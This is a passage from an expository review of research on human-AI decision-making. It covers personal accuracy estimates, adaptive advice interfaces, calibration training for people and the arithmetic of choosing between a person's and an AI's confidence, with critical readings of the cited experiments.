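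$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[w_i\,c_i + (1-w_i)\times 0.5\Big], \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + d_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of neighbouring profiles, $c_i$ is 1 if her rules are right about neighbour *i* and 0 if not, and $d_i$ is that neighbour's distance from the new profile. Ma and colleagues set α to 2, based on the median distance between two profiles in the training data. A neighbour at distance 2 therefore gets half the weight of an identical one, and the other half of its weight goes to 0.5, the accuracy of a guess.

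An example with four neighbours shows how this works.

| Distance | Weight | Her rules | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Right | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.25 | Right | 0.625 |

The contributions add up to 2.625, and dividing by four gives an estimate of about 0.66. Her rules were right about three of the four neighbours, so a simple average would have been 0.75.

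The estimate can fall below 50%, unlike a confidence slider for a choice between two answers. If a person's rules classify every manager as earning over $50,000, but the managers most like the one in the new profile earn less, the system can detect that the person is likely to be wrong, even if they feel certain. But the estimate doesn't use the person's actual answer on the new profile, or anything they notice that their rules leave out.

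Pulling the estimate towards 50% is sensible when the neighbours aren't very similar, but the AI's confidence isn't adjusted in this way. Suppose all ten neighbours are at distance 1 and her rules are right about eight of them. Her estimate is then 70%, the same as the accuracy of an AI that is right 70% of the time. If she is actually right on 80% of such profiles and the rules reproduce her answers perfectly, her estimate has only a 38% chance of exceeding the AI's 70%. The training data contain about 34,000 profiles, so the ten nearest should usually be closer than this, and the problem is likely to be worst for unusual profiles.

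### How accurate the estimates were

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 people, who edited their rules and then judged another 20 profiles alone. The edited rules predicted 80.7% of these answers, and the unedited rules predicted 77.5%. The difference wasn't significant, so the editing may not be worth the time.

Participants' average estimates correlated at 0.482 with their actual accuracy on the later profiles. With 30 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.72. Accuracy over 20 profiles depends partly on luck, so even a perfect method would fall well short of a correlation of 1. However, this correlation is across participants, so it shows that the method can distinguish stronger participants from weaker ones, which is easier than predicting which profiles a particular participant will get wrong.

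In another test, closer to the intended use, the researchers looked only at profiles where either the participant or the AI was right, but not both. The party with the higher estimate was right in 76.4% of these cases. A rule based on AI confidence alone, which favoured the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%, picked the right party in 66.7% (p < 0.05).

The rule based on AI confidence contains no information about people, so the comparison doesn't show that the estimate has to be personal. The system might have done as well with the average person's accuracy on each kind of profile. *From Text to Trust* (2025) gives some reason to think so. It trained a single model of unaided income judgments on pilot study data, and the model predicted people's answers with 81% accuracy, about the same as the personal rules. The two studies used different profiles and participants, so the figures are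 only roughly comparable.

### Three ways to use the estimate

The most direct design shows the participant two gauges side by side, one estimating how likely she is to be right and the other how likely the AI is. Above the gauges, she reads whether she or the AI is probably more likely to be right. The AI's recommendation appears below, and she then gives her final answer.

Ma and colleagues worried that people would trust an imperfect estimate too much. For instance, a doctor whose ability the system overestimates might become too sure of a diagnosis. They therefore designed two interfaces that use the estimates without displaying them.

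In the adaptive workflow, if the participant's estimated chance of being correct is higher than the AI's, she has to answer before she sees its recommendation. If the AI's is higher, she sees the recommendation straight away. The design deliberately uses people's tendency to anchor on the AI's answer.

In the adaptive recommendation design, the participant always sees an explanation of which attributes influenced the AI's prediction. She sees the prediction itself only if the AI's estimated chance of being correct is higher than hers.

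### The main experiment

The main experiment had 289 valid participants, all of whom lived in the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. Everyone judged 20 profiles alone, edited their rules and then judged another 20 in one of five groups. The AI was right on 70% of the profiles.

| Group | Final accuracy | p-value against AI confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 72.1% | |
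| AI confidence alone | 72.0% | |
| Both estimates displayed | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% | 0.078 |

Only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than showing AI confidence alone. The other two improvements were marginal, and all three amount to less than one extra right answer in 20.

Ma and colleagues say all three designs achieved complementary performance, because their averages exceed both 72.1% and 70%. They don't report tests against people working alone. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, and without correction for multiple comparisons, the displayed estimates and the adaptive workflow would just pass the usual threshold for significance, and the adaptive recommendation would just miss it.

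Showing AI confidence alone brought no benefit over working without AI. Ma and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that displaying AI confidence did not improve people's calibration or directly raise their accuracy.

The gains came mainly from reducing over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its confidence agreed with it significantly more often than people in the adaptive workflow (p = 0.017) or the adaptive recommendation group (p < 0.001). They also agreed with it more often than people who saw both estimates, but this difference was marginally significant (p = 0.07). When the AI was right, agreement didn't differ significantly between the new designs and AI confidence alone.

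The gains were small partly because people and the AI were often right about the same profiles. People working alone were right on about 80% of the profiles the AI got right. Since they were right 72.1% of the time overall, they must also have been right on about 54% of the profiles the AI got wrong. That leaves about six profiles in 20 where only the person or only the AI was right, and choosing the correct answer in all six would have given 86% accuracy.

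If the estimates had picked the right party in 76.4% of those cases, as in the validation study, a rule of always taking the answer of the party with the higher estimate would have reached about 79%. People who saw the estimates reached 75.8%. On these figures, the errors in the estimates cost about seven points, and the way people used them cost about three more. (Whether following the higher number is the right rule is a separate question.)

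All participants judged the same 20 profiles, so some of the finer results are fragile. For example, when the AI was confident and wrong, people who saw both estimates were more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence (p = 0.005). This is encouraging because the AI's confidence is most misleading in these cases, but there were only two such profiles.

Ma and colleagues also had no group with random or uninformative estimates, so their experiment can't show how much the estimates themselves contributed. Making people answer first, or hiding the recommendation, could reduce over-reliance even if the system chose at random when to do so. A gauge that showed everyone a flattering number might also make people stick to their own answers more often.

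### How people reacted to the two gauges

The 59 people who saw both estimates described in their own words how they had used them.

| Use of the estimates | Participants |
|---|---|
| Followed whichever party had the higher number | 32% |
| Ignored the numbers | 25% |
| Reconsidered their own decision | 17% |
| Compared the numbers only when they disagreed with the AI | 15% |
| Consulted the numbers only when unsure | 10% |

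People who looked at the estimates only after disagreeing with the AI lost little, because they had no choice to make when their answer matched the AI's. Looking only when unsure is riskier because it misses confident mistakes, which people are least likely to find on their own.

When asked how they saw the estimates, 23% of participants doubted that the system could judge their ability. One pointed out that the AI didn't know them, a reasonable objection to an estimate based on 20 answers and a few rules. Ma and colleagues suggest explaining the method more clearly, which might help people judge how far to trust the estimates but wouldn't make them more accurate.

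Another 13.5% said a high estimate confirmed their own view, and 8% said a low one made them less confident. Even a wrong estimate can therefore change the self-confidence it is meant to replace.

Participants found both the direct display of estimates and the adaptive workflow significantly more complex than seeing AI confidence alone. They were more accepting of the system estimating their ability in the adaptive workflow than in the direct display (p < 0.01), perhaps because the workflow never showed them a number. In the workflow group, 53% said that answering first made them think harder, while 46% said that the changing order had little effect on them.

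### Advising only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a related system with some of the controls that the income experiment lacked. They asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that a criminal defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. Each participant judged 50 defendants on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

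After each initial estimate, a model predicted whether an algorithm's risk assessment would be more accurate than the participant's. The participant saw the assessment only if so. Noti and Chen trained the model on 6,250 estimates by 250 earlier participants, so it needed no history from the current participant. It also used the participant's initial answer, which Ma and colleagues' method ignores.

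| When participants saw the advice | Correct decisions about showing it | Score for final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 |
| When the model predicted it would help | 74.1% | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 100% | 0.825 |

The score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Having to answer first can't explain the differences, because everyone gave an initial estimate. Withholding advice at random did worse than always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing when to show it. The benefit was modest, about a fifth of the improvement that perfect timing would have made over always showing advice.

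Selective advice also led to fewer false alarms than constant advice, but more missed violators. When everyone with an estimated risk above 30% was counted as high-risk, false alarms fell from 38% to 23%, while the share of actual violators whom participants classified as low-risk rose from 42% to 51%. A court might not accept that trade-off, even though the average score improved.

In the group with random timing, participants who happened to receive less advice gave it more weight (a correlation of −0.29), which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Ma and colleagues suspected the opposite in their adaptive recommendation group, where they thought hiding recommendations made people sceptical of the AI. As evidence, they point out that when the AI was right but unsure, this group did worse than people who saw the AI's confidence. A simpler explanation is that the system would often have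 hidden the recommendation in those cases, so participants couldn't follow it.

### New users and changing users

Ma and colleagues' method can't produce an estimate until a person has judged 20 cases and edited her rules, and she would have to repeat this for each new kind of task. The rules also suit a table with five attributes much better than an X-ray or a legal document. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an adviser that chooses when to advise partly from a person's past decisions, and predicts that building one for experts would require extended work with each of them.

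A model trained on other people avoids this problem, but its estimates will be wrong for anyone whose strengths are unusual. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise, a system called Modiste that starts with no information about a new user and learns as she works. Modiste chooses between forms of support, such as showing her a language model's answer or leaving her to decide alone. Its initial estimate of her error rate is 50% under each form. One version then estimates her error rate on a new case from her results on the most similar earlier cases with the same support.

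This uses her real answers instead of answers predicted from rules, but the system needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. That is easy with quiz questions, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. The system also has to try each form of support on her to learn which works best, so she will get the wrong one in some early cases. Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste in simulations and with 80 people, and concluded that personalised support is useful when people differ in the support they need. When they don't, the system does about as well as giving everyone the single best form.

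More recent work uses simpler information about the user. The assistant in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) adapted its answers to users' known expertise, which moderately improved their results on certification exam questions. But its detailed explanations were less helpful to non-experts under time pressure. A person's general level of expertise also can't show which questions they will get wrong. *When not to help* (2025) models a person's chance of being right in different contexts, with and without advice, to decide when the AI should stay silent. However, it assumes the advice is always correct, so it doesn't address how to weigh a person's judgment against an AI's when either could be wrong.

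An estimate based on someone's old answers also goes out of date as they learn or start to imitate the advice. Ma and colleagues kept each person's rules fixed during the second 20 profiles, which was reasonable because participants got no feedback. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who received selective advice improved their initial estimates relative to the algorithm's, so the system advised them less. People who always saw the advice began to imitate it. The algorithm never gave a risk of 0%, and they almost stopped giving it too, although people working alone had been unusually accurate when they gave that answer.

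### Mistaken estimates and personal control

A wrong estimate can mislead people just as misplaced self-confidence can, and errors are hard to avoid when the estimate is based on only ten neighbouring cases. If someone is right on 75% of similar cases, the share they get right in a sample of ten varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Gauges showing 68% for one party and 74% for the other therefore give little reason to prefer either.

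Ma and colleagues suggest telling people how uncertain the estimates are, or avoiding exact percentages. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), which studies an assistant that infers from eye movements where readers are having difficulty, recommends treating such inferences as hypotheses that the assistant should check with the user and make easy to reject. It also warns that frequent checks would become a burden. Someone judging hundreds of cases would likewise find repeated questions about her ability burdensome.

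People have less chance to object when the estimate is hidden from them. In *From Text to Trust*, the system combines its prediction of a person's unaided answer with the AI's recommendation to choose a target decision. It then selects and shows her language-model comments that are likely to move her towards that target. In the income task, 64% of the selected comments supported the AI's recommendation when the recommendation matched the target, compared with 11% when it didn't.

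In experiments with 447 people on incomes and 397 on reoffending, the method reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate than showing the comments in random order. For reoffending, though, the researchers do not report a significant gain in accuracy over a control group that saw no comments. They also warn that someone with bad intentions could choose a different target, such as one biased against a particular group.

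People's ratings may not reveal this kind of influence. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived autonomy between their designs and showing only the AI's confidence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that tailored its arguments to people's circumstances raised the share who reconsidered their decisions from 35.0% to 59.2%, but their ratings of the AI did not detectably change. Participants noticed the tailoring and reported that it had influenced them more, so asking directly about influence may be more informative than asking whether they trusted or liked the system.

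Displaying both estimates at least lets a person see the estimate of her own likely correctness and disregard it, as a quarter of participants did. If the system withholds the recommendation instead, someone who thinks it has overestimated her cannot see the AI's answer.

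## Training people to judge their own accuracy

A system's estimate of how likely people are to be right can be wrong, and a quarter of the people who saw such estimates ignored them. Training people to judge their own accuracy avoids the problem of ignored estimates, because people compare the AI's confidence with their own. Psychologists were testing such training by 1980, and some of their methods reduced overconfidence. It is harder to show that judging their own accuracy better leads people to use advice well.

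### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their answer and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered two-option general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For another ten, they first wrote every reason they could find for and against each option, which took about three minutes per question. Listing reasons made them much better calibrated. The overconfidence that remained was mostly in answers they gave at 90% or 100%.

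The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Calibration improved significantly only for people who wrote just a reason against their answer. Writing just a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people already think of those. People who wrote one of each gained little, and their reasons against were often only qualifications of the reasons in favour.

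Koriat and colleagues conclude that writing a reason against one's answer doesn't help just by making people try harder, since writing a supporting reason also takes effort. But participants found it hardest to write a single opposing reason, and 11 of the 66 people asked to do this wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead. Effort could therefore still be part of the explanation.

In the first experiment, confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and of zero with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one. So the exercise seems to have made people less confident in general, while they still used only the supporting evidence to decide which answers to be surer of. That would improve their calibration if they were overconfident, but wouldn't help them tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

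Later attempts to repeat the effect had mixed results. A 1982 study by Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor found no benefit when people made forecasts, and a conference paper ten years later mentioned further unpublished failures. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their cases. Asking some of them why they might fail did not improve their calibration.

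### Showing people their record

Another approach is to show people how often they have been right at each level of confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had participants answer 200 questions per session, for up to 11 sessions, and gave them detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved, but almost all the improvement came after the first session. The improvement also didn't carry over to questions with different content, even when people used the same confidence scale. Koriat and colleagues infer from the quick improvement that people had learned a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported. Such an adjustment can help someone like Ben, who is right 80% of the time when he says "95%", but not Anna, who gives every answer the same confidence.

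A session of 200 questions also gives people a fairly reliable record of their accuracy. If someone is right 70% of the time, their score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 in a session of 20 questions.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, went a step further and tested whether reducing overconfidence makes people use a decision aid. Participants played a lawyer who had to predict whether prospective jurors would let terminally ill patients end their own lives. The "jurors" were real people from a 1993 American survey. Participants saw five facts about each, including age, party and attendance at religious services, and gave an answer with a confidence from 50% to 100%. By clicking a button, they could also see the prediction of a statistical equation and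 the probability that it was right. They knew that the equation had been right about 77% of the time on the people used to build it. (On new people it was right 74% of the time.)

In three experiments, Sieck and Arkes tried four kinds of training to reduce overconfidence. They gave the training during a first set of cases, then measured its effect on 60 new cases without feedback. The table compares people who didn't receive each kind of training with people who did. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The figures for the second experiment are averages weighted by group size.

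| Training | Overconfidence | Cases where people looked at the equation |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each case (first experiment) | 12 → 11 points | 43% → 30% |
| Reminders to keep track of disagreements with the equation (second) | 7 → 7 points | 28% → 44%* |
| Graphs of confidence and accuracy (second) | 7 → 6 points | 33% → 38% |
| Graphs followed by questions from memory (third) | 10 → 6 points* | 48% → 68%* |

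Seeing 120 right answers made no significant difference to people's overconfidence. Neither did seeing graphs of their own confidence and accuracy, perhaps because they dismissed the first cases as unusually tricky. In the third experiment, 38 of the 75 participants had to recall their average confidence and accuracy from the graph, then say in which direction and by how much they should adjust. The computer didn't let them continue until they had entered the correct figures. On the new cases, their answers matched the equation's 87% of the time and were right 68% of the time, compared with 78% and 64% for the untrained group.

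This is good evidence that calibration training can increase the use of advice. Participants never saw which of their first answers were right, so they couldn't have learned the task from the feedback. The equation became available only after the training, so they couldn't have got used to it either.

The evidence that lower confidence caused the change is weaker. Trained and untrained participants both averaged 74% confidence on the new cases, so the trained group's overconfidence fell only because its accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had expected that seeing the equation's probabilities might raise confidence again, so they ran a separate check without the equation. There, trained participants averaged 71.1% confidence and untrained participants 74.6%, a difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction.

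Trained participants went against the equation less often, but they still greatly overrated their accuracy when they did. Afterwards, they thought they had been right in 54% of those cases, when they had been right in about 20%. Sieck and Arkes suggest that raising people's confidence in the equation may be more practical than lowering their confidence in themselves.

### Three methods on the income task

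In their 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues adapted these ideas to the income task. Their second study left out the AI so that its advice couldn't affect the 241 participants' confidence. Everyone judged ten practice profiles and then another 20. A control group of 62 gave only an answer and a confidence rating for each, while the others used one of three methods.

The 57 people in the first group had to consider the opposite answer before they rated their confidence. They said which features of the profile might favour that answer and gave the most likely reason their own could be wrong.

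The 67 people in the betting group had 200 coins, worth $1 in total, and could bet up to ten on each answer. They won or lost the amount they bet, but saw no running balance because it would have revealed the answers.

The feedback group (55 people) judged 20 extra profiles before the 20 main ones. After each answer, they learned the actual income and saw a label showing whether their confidence had matched the result. At the end, they saw their accuracy, their average confidence and a chart comparing the two at five levels of confidence. They received no feedback on the main profiles.

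| Method | Accuracy against control | ECE against control | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the opposite | Higher | Lower | Higher than in all other groups |
| Betting | Higher | No significant difference | No worse than control |
| Calibration feedback | Higher | Lower | No worse than control |

Ma and colleagues suggest that losing coins was not motivating enough. A person who is 65% sure gains an average of three coins, or one and a half cents, by betting the maximum. But a larger prize wouldn't solve the problem that, at even odds, betting the maximum earns the most on average whether the person is 55% or 95% sure.

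The match label in the feedback group is also flawed, because anyone who tried to collect matches would become overconfident. Suppose a participant has a 65% chance of being right, and the line between low and high confidence is 75%. If she honestly reports 65%, she gets a match only when she is wrong, which is 35% of the time. If she reports 90%, she gets a match 65% of the time. The chart at the end corrects for this, but it has only about four answers at each level of confidence, which is too few to be reliable.

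A lower ECE doesn't prove that people got better at judging their own accuracy, because all three methods also made people more accurate. If someone's confidence averages 80% and her accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the gap halves even though her confidence hasn't changed. None of the methods significantly changed the share of either overconfident or underconfident mismatches.

Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that their confidence reflected how often they were right. The control group agreed more strongly than the people who thought of the opposite or received feedback, although it was the worst calibrated. This is partly to be expected, since people who have just seen their mistakes have less reason to think they judge themselves well. But it means that asking people whether they need calibration training is a poor way to find those who do.

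### Using the training with an AI

The third study by Ma and colleagues tested whether calibration feedback helps people who work with an AI. Of its 117 participants, 57 completed the feedback session with 20 extra profiles, and 60 went almost straight to the main task. Both groups then judged 20 profiles with an AI that displayed its confidence and was right on 75% of them.

The trained group had a lower ECE on its initial answers and was more accurate both before and after seeing the advice. It also had lower under-reliance, but there was no significant change in over-reliance or in accuracy when the person had initially disagreed with the AI.

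That last result is the important one because it depends least on how good people were at the task before they saw the advice. Under-reliance here includes mistakes people made before the advice, so it falls if they start out with fewer. Suppose untrained people are initially right on 11 of the 15 profiles that the AI gets right, and trained people on 12. If both groups switch in 27% of disagreements, under-reliance is 19% for untrained people and 15% for trained people. The trained group looks better at using advice, although both groups switch at the same rate.

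The trained group's final accuracy exceeded the AI's 75%, which Ma and colleagues present as a sign of potential for complementary performance. But the AI's advice did not significantly improve the group's accuracy. Participants' initial answers were already right 78% of the time, which accounts for most of their advantage over the AI.

### Better calibration or more practice?

The trained participants had seen the actual incomes of 20 more people than the untrained ones, so they may just have learned more about who earns over $50,000. Ma and colleagues think the training made participants reason more carefully. Their second study gives this some support, because thinking of the opposite and betting also raised accuracy, and neither method revealed any answers. However, those two methods made people stop and think during the main task, whereas the feedback in the third study ended before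 the main task began.

Practice with answers doesn't always help. In the first experiment by Sieck and Arkes, people without the equation were 62% accurate if they had seen the right answers to 120 cases and 61% accurate if they hadn't. Predicting a juror's opinion from five facts may be harder to learn than predicting income, so practice could still help in the income task.

Researchers could separate the two causes by giving all participants the 20 extra profiles with answers, but showing only half the participants the record of their own confidence. The tutorial He and colleagues tested also leaves the cause unclear, because it taught people about the task as well as about their mistakes.

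In the third study, when trained people disagreed with the AI, they more often ended up with the answer of whichever party was more confident. They didn't switch significantly more or less often overall, which suggests that they chose better when to switch. This result is harder to explain by practice, but people who keep their own answer also count as following the more confident party if they are more confident than the AI. Practice could therefore raise this measure if it made people more confident and they kept their answers as often as before. Comparing switch rates at the same levels of human and AI confidence would settle whether practice explains the result.

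### Why some errors became more common

Training reduced errors on profiles where the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong. Trained people made significantly more errors than untrained people on the other profiles, where the AI was unsure and right or confident and wrong.

This follows from siding with the more confident party. A hypothetical participant judges the mix of profiles from the first study by Ma and colleagues, where the AI's confidence averaged 90% on half the profiles and 60% on the other half. She is 75% sure of every answer and always sides with the more confident party.

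| AI's answer | Profiles | What she does in a disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 9 | Takes the AI's answer | Right |
| Unsure and wrong | 4 | Keeps her own | Right |
| Unsure but right | 6 | Keeps her own | Wrong |
| Confident but wrong | 1 | Takes the AI's answer | Wrong |

She gets every disagreement right on the first 13 profiles and wrong on the other seven. Someone who ignored confidence and switched at random would make errors on both kinds of profile.

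Ma and colleagues argue that training still does more good than harm, because a calibrated AI's confidence will match its correctness more often than not. The two matched in 13 of the 20 profiles here, but in only four of the 10 where the AI was unsure. They also recommend checking that the AI is calibrated before training people. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented these errors, since this AI was already calibrated. The paper also suggests teaching people which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong, which might help them spot some of these errors.

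### What each method needs and whom it could harm

The methods differ more in what they require than in how well they have worked so far.

| Method | Known answers | Time | Incentives | Who could be worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons against one's answer | None | Extra work on every case | None | People who already doubt their right answers |
| Betting | Needed to settle the bets | Little | Money or points | People who dislike risk |
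| Calibration feedback | Dozens, preferably hundreds | A session beforehand | None | People with an unusually lucky or unlucky record |

Looking for reasons against an answer suits rare, important decisions, where nobody will know the truth for years and a few more minutes don't matter. It takes too long for someone who has to judge hundreds of cases a day. It may also make an underconfident person even less confident. If someone is right 80% of the time but only 65% sure, listing reasons she might be wrong could lead her to accept bad advice.

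Ma and colleagues suggest that betting could make risk-takers more confident and cautious people less confident, regardless of how accurate they are. Betting is also hard to imagine in a hospital or a court.

Feedback can raise confidence as well as lower it, so it is the only one of the three that can correct an underconfident person directly. But it can also mislead people whose confidence is already accurate. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time and always says she is 75% confident. On 20 cases, she has about a 10% chance of scoring 60% or less and a 9% chance of scoring 90% or more. Nearly one in five people like her would therefore be wrongly told that their confidence was at least 15 points off. Longer sessions reduce this problem, and telling people how uncertain their scores are would also help.

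Takayanagi and colleagues propose moving a person's confidence to a chosen level without trying to make it accurate, which they call self-confidence shaping. In their share price experiment, people adopted the AI's answer in 42% of disagreements when their confidence was low and in 23% when it was high. Lowering people's confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong should therefore help them follow good advice and reject bad advice. They claim that this could improve team performance by nearly 50%.

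That figure is an upper bound from a scenario analysis in which nobody's confidence was shaped. It is a relative change in how often people accept the AI's answer, so a fall from 42% to 23% would count as a 45% improvement. The scenario also assumes that the system can identify when the AI is right, in which case it could give people the right answer. Takayanagi and colleagues found that the tone of a company summary was associated with people's confidence even when the facts stayed the same, and they suggest rewording texts to shape that confidence. Setting people's confidence this way would leave them knowing less about their own accuracy than before.

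### Learning from an AI's doubts

Ordinary calibration training takes many cases and often an instructor. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn calibration just by watching an AI express uncertainty, and whether what they learn lasts after the AI is removed. In this preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images, seeing the right answer after each. They then practised with an AI, seeing its prediction after each image, and finally judged new images without AI or feedback.

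Three groups saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its answers, without probabilities.

The group with the overcautious AI became better calibrated, with its ECE falling by 4.6 percentage points, while the other groups' calibration hardly changed. In the researchers' fitted model, when an average member of this group gave a probability of 95%, the actual chance was about 70% at the start and about 83% by the end. All three groups became roughly three points more accurate, with no evidence of a difference between them, so greater skill can't explain why only one became better calibrated.

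In *As Confidence Aligns*, everyone worked with the same 80% confident AI, so it was unclear whether the AI's confidence figures had caused the change in people's confidence. This study randomly varied how confident the AI appeared, and people who saw a more cautious AI became more cautious. Those who saw a very confident AI didn't become more extreme, but nearly half of their judgments were already 10% or lower, or 90% or higher.

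The improvement seems to come mainly from people lowering their confidence in every judgment. If the cautious AI's group had learned which cells were hard to judge, its discrimination should have improved more than the other groups', but it didn't improve credibly more. In this respect, the lesson resembles the simple adjustment that people learned in 1980. The final test used the same kind of image as the training, and nobody had to decide whether to take advice, so the test doesn't show whether people could apply the lesson to another task or to disagreements with an AI.

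*Designing Against Deskilling*, another recent study, had less encouraging results. It gave one of its five groups (144 people) feedback meant to make them monitor their own thinking while they used a chatbot. They underestimated their test scores by 0.60 questions on average, about as much as people who used the chatbot without such feedback. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better (75% against 70%). Self-assessment did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the test had only six questions, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

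Regular use of AI could also undo the training. In one study, people who asked a chatbot for planning advice showed a weaker link between confidence and accuracy. But the second study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* randomly assigned who saw advice, and there the advice made no difference to that link. Advice itself may therefore do little harm to calibration, but neither study followed people who had been trained.

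### Calibrating both sides together

People who judge their own accuracy perfectly can still misread the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues found that people sometimes chose wrongly even when their own confidence and the AI's both matched the facts. The researchers call for research on "dual calibration", which would train people to interpret the AI's confidence as well as their own.

The task in *Learning to Trust* (2026) could provide the part of the training that deals with the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether an AI's assessment of a visual task was right, and could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was overconfident or underconfident for some participants, while for others it was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. The experiment took about nine minutes, so this training could easily follow a session of feedback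 on people's own confidence. Comparing people who receive one kind of training, both or neither would show whether the two together do more than either alone.

Designers can also adjust the confidence an AI displays to account for how people read it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) made this adjustment to a calibrated model using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make decisions. The paper reports that people made better decisions as a result. It also describes a 2022 study in which people's final answers became more accurate when an AI's displayed confidence was higher than it should have been.

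An AI that overstates its confidence can help people with their current decision, while one that understates it can teach them to be less overconfident later. These aims conflict if one display must serve both. Someone who is 80% sure would have good reason to listen to an AI that is right 94% of the time, but she might keep her own answer if its overcautious display showed 70%. Using the cautious display only in training would avoid this, as long as people then learn that the AI they work with is more reliable than the one in training seemed.

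## When a less confident person should overrule a more confident AI

A person who judges her own accuracy well still needs a rule for choosing between her answer and the AI's. The obvious rule is to follow whichever of them is more confident. The people Ma and colleagues trained did this more often than untrained people, and they made more errors when the AI was confident and wrong. The rule is still the best policy under certain assumptions, but when one of those assumptions doesn't hold, a less confident person can have good reason to keep her answer.

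### Where the rule comes from

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are right equally often. A person chooses A with 60% confidence, an AI gives B with 90% confidence, and both are calibrated. Their errors are independent given the truth, so among cases with the same right answer, the AI is wrong equally often whether the person is right or wrong. Wrongly choosing A is as bad as wrongly choosing B.

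If A is right, the person is right (probability 0.6) and the AI is wrong (0.1), which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If B is right, the person is wrong (0.4) and the AI is right (0.9), which has a probability of 0.36. The chance that she is right, given that they disagree in this way, is

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.36} = 0.143$$

In 42 disagreements of this kind, she would be right in about six and the AI in 36. With *h* for her confidence and *a* for the AI's, the general formula is

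$$\text{odds that she is right} = \frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

Here the odds that she is right are 1.5 × 1/9, or 1 to 6. The odds favour her only if *h* is greater than *a*, so she should follow the more confident party. In the income case from the start, where she says "over" at 65% and the AI says "under" at 85%, she has about a 25% chance of being right.

The formula also shows how close the choice is. If she is 60% sure and the AI is 65% sure, she should switch to the AI's answer, but her own will be right 45% of the time.

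### Choosing by confidence in practice

Some of the evidence for the rule comes from pairs of people. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes a 2010 experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs judged the contrast of visual patterns and discussed their disagreements. The pairs did better than either member alone only if the two were similarly accurate and their joint decisions gave more weight to the more confident member.

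In 2012, Asher Koriat got a similar benefit without any discussion by taking the more confident member's answer in each pair. But on questions that most people got wrong, this did worse than relying on the better member. People tend to be confident in answers that many others would also give, so on those questions the less confident person is more likely to be right. Someone can be calibrated over a whole test even if, on a few of its questions, high confidence is a sign that her answer is wrong.

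In 2022, Steyvers and colleagues analysed when a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone. As Li and Steyvers summarise it, the difference in accuracy between the two has to fall within a certain range, which depends on how strongly their confidence is correlated. To see why, suppose both are calibrated and the pair always takes the more confident party's answer. The AI is 90% sure on half the cases and 60% sure on the other half, so it is right 75% of the time.

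| Person's confidence | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, unrelated to the AI's | 75% | 75% | 82.5% |
| 90% or 60%, high on the same cases as the AI's | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% or 50%, unrelated to the AI's | 60% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Always 55% | 55% | 75% | 75% |

A person who is right only 60% of the time can still help, because she is sometimes surer than the AI when the AI is unsure. Someone who is always 55% sure adds nothing, because she is never surer than the AI. A person as accurate as the AI also adds nothing if she is unsure on exactly the same cases.

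### When the stated confidence is wrong

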